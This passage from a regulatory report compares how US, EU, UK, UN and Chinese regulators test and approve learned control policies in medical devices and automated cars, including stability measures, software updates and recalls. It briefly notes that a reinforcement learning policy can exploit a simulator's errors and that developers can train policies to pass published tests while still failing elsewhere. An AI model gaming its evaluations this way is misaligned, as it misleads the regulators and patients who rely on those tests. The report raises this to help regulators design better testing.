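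The law also lets FDA require a manufacturer to notify the agency if a device does not work as intended under its plan. FDA encourages early discussion of plans for high-risk and life-sustaining devices, which could include a pump that controls blood pressure.

Few AI devices had change control plans when FDA published its 2024 guidance. Carvalho et al. (2025) count 1,016 devices with AI or machine learning authorised by the end of that year, of which 15, or about 1.5%, had such a plan. The share may have risen since, because manufacturers now have final guidance to follow.

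### Devices that treat patients without waiting for approval

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices applies to systems that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust treatment in response. One of its examples is a system that changes fluid or drug infusion rates according to blood pressure. A sepsis policy connected directly to a pump would be such a device.

For such devices, FDA recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The standard is voluntary in this context. It includes several measures of how the patient responds, which the table explains for a controller lowering glucose to a target.

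| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Response time | How quickly glucose responds |
| Settling time | How long glucose takes to reach the target range and stay there |
| Relative overshoot | How far glucose falls below the target, as a share of the intended fall |
| Steady-state deviation | The gap that remains after glucose has settled |
| Tracking error | The gap between glucose and the target as conditions change |

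These measures would have revealed the fault in the insulin controller that ignored earlier doses. It was supposed to lower glucose by 6 mmol/L, from 14 to 8, but glucose fell to 1.6, which is 6.4 below the target. The relative overshoot was therefore 107% (6.4/6). A 20% limit would have required glucose to stay above 6.8 mmol/L. FDA's guidance sets no limit, so the manufacturer has to choose one and show that it is safe for the intended patients.

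FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider limiting the dose, how fast it changes and the total amount delivered, including any drug to which the body has not yet responded. Limiting the total in this way would address the controller's repeated insulin doses. FDA mentions damping as a way to avoid oscillations, but adds that not every limit suits every device.

A controller can also cause harm by keeping a measurement so steady that it hides a patient's decline. Suppose the controller holds a worsening patient's blood pressure at its target by raising the vasopressor dose from 0.1 to 0.5 mcg/kg/min. The blood pressure alarm never sounds, although a nurse raising the dose by hand would have noticed the problem. FDA therefore recommends showing users the current and past doses, which would also help them see whether the dose is oscillating.

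If the device detects a fault, it should switch to a fallback. In one of the FDA's examples, a sensor becomes disconnected and the pump continues at a preset rate while alerting the user. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise, the controller might repeat a dose that a nurse has already given.

Some devices use different control algorithms for different phases of treatment. FDA recommends designing these devices so that switching algorithms does not disrupt therapy. Manufacturers could reasonably apply the same principle when an updated policy takes over a patient's treatment, although the guidance does not discuss that case.

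### How FDA wants closed-loop devices tested

The guidance recommends testing the device with the full range of expected patients and under the worst conditions the manufacturer can foresee. These include sensor noise, failed pumps and other drugs that change the patient's response. Graphs of the response over time should cover periods when the target stays the same, because a system may oscillate even then.

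Manufacturers need to check timing separately. In an FDA example, researchers tested a dosing rule with hourly adjustments, but a device applies it more often. The manufacturer should consider how the more frequent adjustments affect safety. The sepsis studies support this advice, since changing the time step changed how often the trained policies recommended vasopressors.

Manufacturers can do some of this testing on simulated patients. FDA recommends comparing the patient model with independent data, and says the model used to evaluate a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it. This is especially important in reinforcement learning, because a policy trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and a test in the same simulator would reward it for doing so.

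In the guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and the data, but otherwise makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises them to discuss their test plans with the agency. This leaves an important gap for learned policies, because the guidance does not specify how many times to repeat training or how much the resulting policies may differ.

### Binding rules for automated insulin dosing

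Software that calculates insulin doses and sends them to a pump has to meet binding requirements. FDA created this category in December 2019 after an application from Tandem Diabetes Care for its Control-IQ system, and added the requirements to its regulations in 2022 with FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Among other things, the manufacturer must:

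- provide clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic use
- show that intended users can operate the device safely
- keep treatment safe when the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor
- ensure safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified limits
- show that it has adequately controlled every hazard
- keep a record of dosing commands, faults and alarms

None of these requirements mentions stability, oscillation or convergence. A controller that regularly caused large glucose swings would probably perform badly in the clinical data, but a trial could miss swings that affect only a few users or occur only during illness. To look for rare harm, FDA can require further data collection after the device goes on sale. The record of commands would then help investigators work out whether the controller caused the swings.

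Insulet's Omnipod 5 is an authorised system that adapts to its user. FDA (2025) cleared a version of its algorithm under this regulation on 3 December 2025. The pump is a small pod that the user wears and replaces about every three days. With each new pod, the system updates its estimate of how much insulin the user needs, based on recent use. Between updates, it adjusts insulin delivery based on glucose sensor readings.

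Published descriptions of the Omnipod 5 algorithm call it model predictive control, which uses a model to predict future glucose and chooses the insulin delivery with the best predicted result. Reinforcement learning instead learns a policy by trial, error and reward, so the Omnipod 5 is not known to use it. A database entry for the 2025 clearance lists "N/A" under AI and machine learning, but this is weak evidence because the field may be incomplete.

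The Omnipod 5 also has a fallback for missing glucose data. According to Innolitics, if the controller receives no data for 20 minutes, it enters a limited mode that delivers no more than the preprogrammed background rate of insulin. It returns to full automatic control when it receives a valid reading.

The system changes its doses as it learns about the user, but the rule for changing them stays the same. A clinical trial can therefore test the device and its way of adapting together. Retraining a neural network is harder to test in advance, because the new network may respond differently in situations unrelated to the new data.

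### What the European Union requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatability is close to predictability, so it does not ensure a steady dose when the readings fluctuate, or that a retrained policy will agree with the old one.

Before selling most medical software in the EU, a manufacturer needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether products comply with the law. Closed-loop systems that largely determine a patient's treatment are in the highest risk class. The manufacturer may need the notified body to approve later changes that could affect safety or performance.

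The AI Act adds further duties. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI medical devices that need a notified body automatically count as high-risk under the Act. Industry groups wanted these devices to follow the medical device rules alone. EU lawmakers rejected this when they amended the Act in 2026, but they delayed the high-risk requirements and tried to reduce duplication.

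| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force. |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying the Act alongside product rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit because other rules already give equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in medical devices, a year later than originally planned. |

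The requirements could change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing notes that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for medical devices and applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

### Learning after sale under the AI Act

Two provisions of the AI Act deal with high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, but it differs from the loop in which a controller gives insulin and then measures the effect on glucose.

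Suppose doctors give a drug to 100 of every 1,000 patients. A policy trained on their records recommends it half as often, and doctors follow the policy. If the developer retrains on the new records and the same thing happens each time, only 12 or 13 of every 1,000 patients receive the drug under the third version. Even if the drug works well for some patients, the records contain too few cases to show this. The policy may look increasingly settled because following it no longer produces the evidence that could correct it.

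Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the US change control plan, but the medical device rules still require manufacturers to seek approval for certain changes, so a manufacturer has to check both sets of rules before relying on a planned update.

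Under the 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act, a manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can generally keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption avoids disrupting the supply of existing devices, but it may discourage manufacturers from improving them. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant design change.

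The amendments also created a list of technical categories that notified bodies use to show which kinds of AI they are qualified to assess. One category covers systems that "learn from their environment". This could mean reinforcement learning systems, which learn from the results of actions, or any system that continues to learn during use. The list doesn't specify which. A frozen dosing policy trained by reinforcement learning entirely on old hospital records might fit better under the category for structured data.

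### The United Kingdom's approach

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports planned changes and, with the FDA and Health Canada, issued five principles for change control plans. According to the summary in Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*, plans should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the product.

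These principles are guidance rather than law. "Focused" means limited to clearly defined changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan to retrain a policy on new records and check it against fixed pass marks could meet this principle, but a plan that allowed any change that increased the policy's reward would not, because nobody could specify the changes in advance.

### Does a clinician's review change the rules?

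In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images or certain signals from monitoring equipment does not qualify.

A sepsis policy that displayed only a recommended dose would probably not qualify, because the doctor could not see why the neural network chose it. A program that also showed the relevant guideline and patient measurements would have a stronger case. Unstable recommendations are harder to review independently. If a small change in blood pressure switches the recommendation from no vasopressor to the maximum dose, the clinician needs to know whether the switch has a medical reason or the two actions were nearly tied.

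The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions normally belongs in at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class. It belongs in class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An adviser for vasopressor doses could plausibly fall into class III even if a doctor made every final decision.

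The stricter European approach has some justification, because a busy doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so. FDA recognises a similar problem in closed-loop devices, where users may trust automation too much. If the safety of such a device depends on users noticing a problem and stepping in, FDA recommends that manufacturers test whether users do so.

### Should medical models stay frozen?

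The main argument for freezing a model is that the evidence then applies to the version patients receive. If a policy keeps learning, its doses can change after the regulator has reviewed it, possibly during a patient's treatment.

The argument against freezing a policy is that medicine and patients change. A policy trained on the records behind the ICU-Sepsis model and never updated would reflect treatment from at least 14 years ago. A hospital may also replace its sensors or start treating a different group of patients. The FDA describes AI's ability to improve, including by learning from real-world data, as one of its greatest potential benefits.

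As a compromise, a manufacturer can use a change control plan to keep each version frozen while patients use it, and retrain and test the next version separately. This avoids unreviewed changes from one day to the next, and the delay between versions matters little if medical practice changes over years. The delay matters more when adapting to an individual, whose need for insulin may change within days. A fixed rule for adjusting each user's doses, like the one in the Omnipod 5, is easier to test than a network that retrains itself on each user.

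How often a manufacturer should update also depends on how quickly it can gather evidence. A hospital that treats 50 suitable patients a month would need six months for a silent trial of 300 patients. If the manufacturer released a new version every month, each would be replaced long before its trial was complete. Ten similar hospitals could finish the same trial in less than three weeks, but their combined result might hide a problem that occurred in only one of them.

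## What do road vehicle regulators require?

Road vehicle regulators, like medical ones, judge the finished product. None of the main rules on automated driving appears to require training to converge, and most apply to any driving software, whether or not its developer used reinforcement learning. Countries differ mainly in whether the government examines a car before it goes on sale or steps in afterwards.

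### Approval before sale and self-certification

In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and China, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a new type of car. An authority examines documents and sample vehicles, and its approval covers every car built to the same design. If the car has a learned driving policy, the authority can ask how the manufacturer trained and tested the policy, and can refuse approval if the answers are inadequate.

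In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars already on sale, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. It has no performance standard for a complete automated driving system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, quotes NHTSA as saying that the data and methods for such a standard do not yet exist. A company can therefore deploy a learned policy on public roads without showing NHTSA how it trained the policy, if the car meets the existing standards and the state allows it.

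### The United Nations rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. On 24 June 2026 it approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task without a person. The two sets have the same requirements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, but belong to two agreements with different members.

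UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. It will not apply in countries that object.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that each member is expected to start that process for all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it has decided it cannot.

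Under both sets of rules, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The table lists the main parts, and its last column suggests how an authority could use each one to look for unstable decisions, although the rules do not specifically require this.

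| Part | What the manufacturer faces | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audits of how it manages risk throughout the system's life | Ask whether it compares policies from several training runs |
| Tests | Simulation, test track and public roads, with checks on the simulator's credibility | Repeat a scene with small sensor errors and compare the braking |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence, with an independent review | Ask for a claim about unnecessary switching |
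| Confirmatory tests | The authority may run tests of its own | Choose scenes that the developer did not train on |
| In-service reporting | Reports of serious events, and regular reports | Look for sudden braking among the causes |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that the draft did not specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company. The draft did set some direct requirements for driving: the system must not cause collisions, must obey traffic rules and must not unreasonably disrupt traffic.

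The last of these could apply to a car that hesitates. However, draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows for other drivers having to slow down when a car joins a main road or waits to turn. An authority would have to decide when waiting becomes unreasonable. Under the same guidance, any collision during testing should lead to a root cause analysis. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer has to show how it dealt with the cause before getting approval.

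### When the car gives up

The UN rules distinguish systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if the person does not respond, the car must fall back by itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means stopping. A Canadian proposal of September 2026 gives a traffic lane, the hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of where the car might end up.

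The requirements are less settled for what happens after the car stops. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on European requirements, the standards cover the driving situation until the car is at a standstill. The UN drafting group put off deciding what to do when the stopping place a car selects contributes to a later collision.

The San Francisco power cut exposed two related gaps, which regulators have since begun to discuss. The United Kingdom has suggested new requirements for what a car should do when expected help from a remote operator does not arrive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Both were still proposals in October 2026.

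Handing control back to a person can also go wrong. Canada, three European countries and a safety group want the system to reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person takes over, and to be allowed to increase them again if the car becomes unsafe. This is sensible, but the person and the software could end up correcting each other, so a test of the handover should check that control does not pass back and forth.

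### Software updates and learning during use

UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to have an approved process for managing software updates, and to work out before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval or obtain a new one. The car's software carries an identification number so that inspectors can check which approved version is installed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026.

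It is hard to say which updates to a learned policy should count as changes to the product. Adding motorway driving obviously does. If a manufacturer retrains the policy on new data, the list of features stays the same, but the car may act differently in thousands of situations. Comparing how the two versions act would therefore reveal more than comparing their descriptions.

The UN group's plan for its next phase includes "system updates and thresholds", which suggests that the adopted rules do not settle this question. The plan also lists "software parameter adaptation", which the published summary does not define but which could cover a car that adjusts its own policy during use. Such a car would fit poorly with type approval, because it could soon differ from the version the authority examined. Intermediate drafts of any rule changes are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January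 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Two papers from October 2026, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs, propose different ways of dealing with AI:

- The Netherlands would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes. Authorities would then not need special tests for AI products or a new approval for each model update.
- Japan wants to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the sensors to choosing the action. It is concerned that their decisions are hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

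The Dutch approach would speed up updates, but an auditor could approve a careful process that still produces a worse policy. The approach also depends on auditors who know what to look for. An earlier proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how AI systems are developed. Japan's concern about reproducibility is more relevant to unstable decisions, but its paper only sets out steps for discussing possible rules.

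### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires an audit of safety management, tests, and reporting after sale. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure.

Road testing could hardly show that a car meets this figure. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million kilometres, or about twice the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A manufacturer seeking its first approval therefore has to rely mainly on simulation and argument.

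### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A statement of safety principles is meant to explain how officials should judge whether a car meets these requirements. Under the Act, the principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall.

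A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the standard, even after the company replaces the software. Officials can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car falls short. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads as well.

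Whether officials allow an update will depend heavily on whether they apply the principles to average safety or to particular situations. Suppose a retrained policy prevents ten collisions a year at ordinary junctions but causes two at level crossings. The roads are safer overall, so one of the Act's two aims could support allowing the update. But a careful driver would not make the new mistake, so the other aim could support refusing it.

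### China

China has issued a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, or Level 4 systems, which do not. GlobalAutoRegs gives the publication date as 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

China's industry ministry said the standard builds on the UN rules but adds more detailed technical requirements (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). For example, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes as part of its fallback. An inspector can test this ability on a track, but the requirement does not ensure that the car will choose the right moment to change lanes. A learned policy might waver over that choice.

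### The United States

Federal oversight in late 2026 still consists mainly of crash reports, investigations and recalls. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) seeks to reinstate this requirement for three years, but would ask companies for less information, focusing on what matters most for safety. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting remains essential.

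A company needs an exemption if its car does not meet a federal standard, for example because it has no steering wheel. An otherwise ordinary car with a learned driving policy may not need one. The usual procedure allows a manufacturer up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on how it should handle exemptions for commercial use.

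NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and monitoring. The public can comment until at least July 2027.

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state can limit where the cars drive, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

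Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. These powers let officials act on bad decisions that do not cause a crash, but only after somebody has seen them.

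### A recall, from collision to update

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. Waymo's software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo traced both collisions to the mismatch between the direction the pickup was facing and the direction it was travelling. It began installing corrected software on 20 December and had updated its fleet by 12 January 2024. In February, after the repair, it filed a recall covering 444 cars.

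Both cars ran the same software and made the same wrong prediction. Because the mistake was stable, a check for action oscillation might have missed it. The shared software made the problem easier to identify, and one update could correct every car.

US law requires a manufacturer to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its cars have a safety defect. If the manufacturer corrects the defect with new software, NHTSA does not approve that software before its release. If the correction involves retraining, the manufacturer has to check for itself whether the new policy behaves worse in other situations.

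Corrections can also be inadequate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that could drive past stopped school buses. The company had already updated the software in November, but Austin's school district reported more violations afterward.

### Which unstable decisions would regulators find?

The rules are better at finding harmful results than at finding the instability behind them. The table compares the main cases.

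| Problem | Before approval | In use |
|---|---|---|
| The car switches rapidly between braking and coasting | Tests could reveal it if the authority examines the braking commands | Crashes, complaints or sudden-braking data could reveal it |
| The car waits too long | A timed test could reveal it | Blocked traffic makes it visible |
| A retrained policy behaves differently in a rare situation | Tests reveal it only if they include that situation | It may stay hidden until an incident |
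| Separate training runs give different policies | An auditor would have to ask for the other policies | Nobody sees the difference while the fleet uses one policy |

Recall law can cover erratic braking, but a recall may take a long time. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after reports that cars operated by Cruise, another robotaxi company, braked too hard or stopped unexpectedly. Cruise did not recall the nearly 1,200 cars until August 2024.

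A retrained policy is harder to check. If it makes a new mistake in one of every 1,000 scenes and an authority tests 50 scenes chosen at random, there is only a 5% chance that the tests include such a scene. The authority would need to test about 3,000 scenes to raise that chance to 95%. It could improve its odds by testing scenes where the old and new policies disagree, but it would need access to both policies.

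Crash reports may not fill the gap. Suppose the rare situation arises once every million kilometres, and the fleet drives 26 million kilometres a month, roughly the monthly distance Waymo's cars covered in the first half of 2026. If the new policy chooses wrongly in half of these situations, it makes about 13 wrong decisions a month. If one in 50 of these leads to a crash, there is about one crash every four months, so the company may have replaced the policy before a crash occurs.

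The UN rules provide for reports of some problems besides crashes. But the standards organisation SAE proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supported that conclusion. Under that guidance, a manufacturer could see its cars switching actions, judge the risk acceptable and not report the switching as a safety risk.

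Near misses could provide earlier warning. The European Commission presented research in October 2026 that tested two measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. However, it does not measure switching, because a car can brake on and off for no reason on an empty road.

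The new UN regulation also has gaps between what it requires and how authorities assess it. A British review in September 2026 found that some requirements have no specific assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement. The drafting group has not yet decided how to resolve these gaps.

### Outcomes or technical limits?

Car manufacturers generally prefer rules about results. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but objected to much of the safety management and safety case sections. It argues that rules about a company's internal process do not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and that extensive paperwork can slow improvements. It also says that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft would require. The AAMVA (2026), which represents US state vehicle administrators, also supported focusing on performance.

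The industry also finds some of the outcomes too vague or too strict. The Alliance says nobody can yet measure "a competent and careful human driver", and that a flat ban on causing collisions ignores stopping distances and hidden obstacles. It wants measurable tests based on particular scenes, which is close to what critics who want more technical detail are asking for.

Those critics include the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. ETSC warned in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that broader UN rules for driver assistance would let risky technology onto European roads. It later joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing exact requirements for how an automated car should warn a person to take over. Inspectors can test cars against specific requirements, which also make it harder for a manufacturer to excuse a weakness.

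An older UN rule shows how a technical limit can catch indecision. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and its original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, according to the copy published by MarkLines. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay in responding. The rule also requires the other car's sideways movement to have been visible for a short time beforehand.

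If the difference in speed is 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A policy that wavers for half a second before braking at 6 m/s² would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 15 km/h and fail the test, regardless of why it wavered.

A drawback of published tests is that developers can train for them. They could add the cut-in formula to the reward and produce a policy that handles cut-ins correctly but still hesitates when a pedestrian steps out. Authorities can make this harder by publishing the limit but keeping the exact scenes secret. They could also repeat each scene with small sensor errors and cap how often the car's decision may change. This technical rule would address instability directly and apply equally to reinforcement learning, imitation learning and handwritten software.
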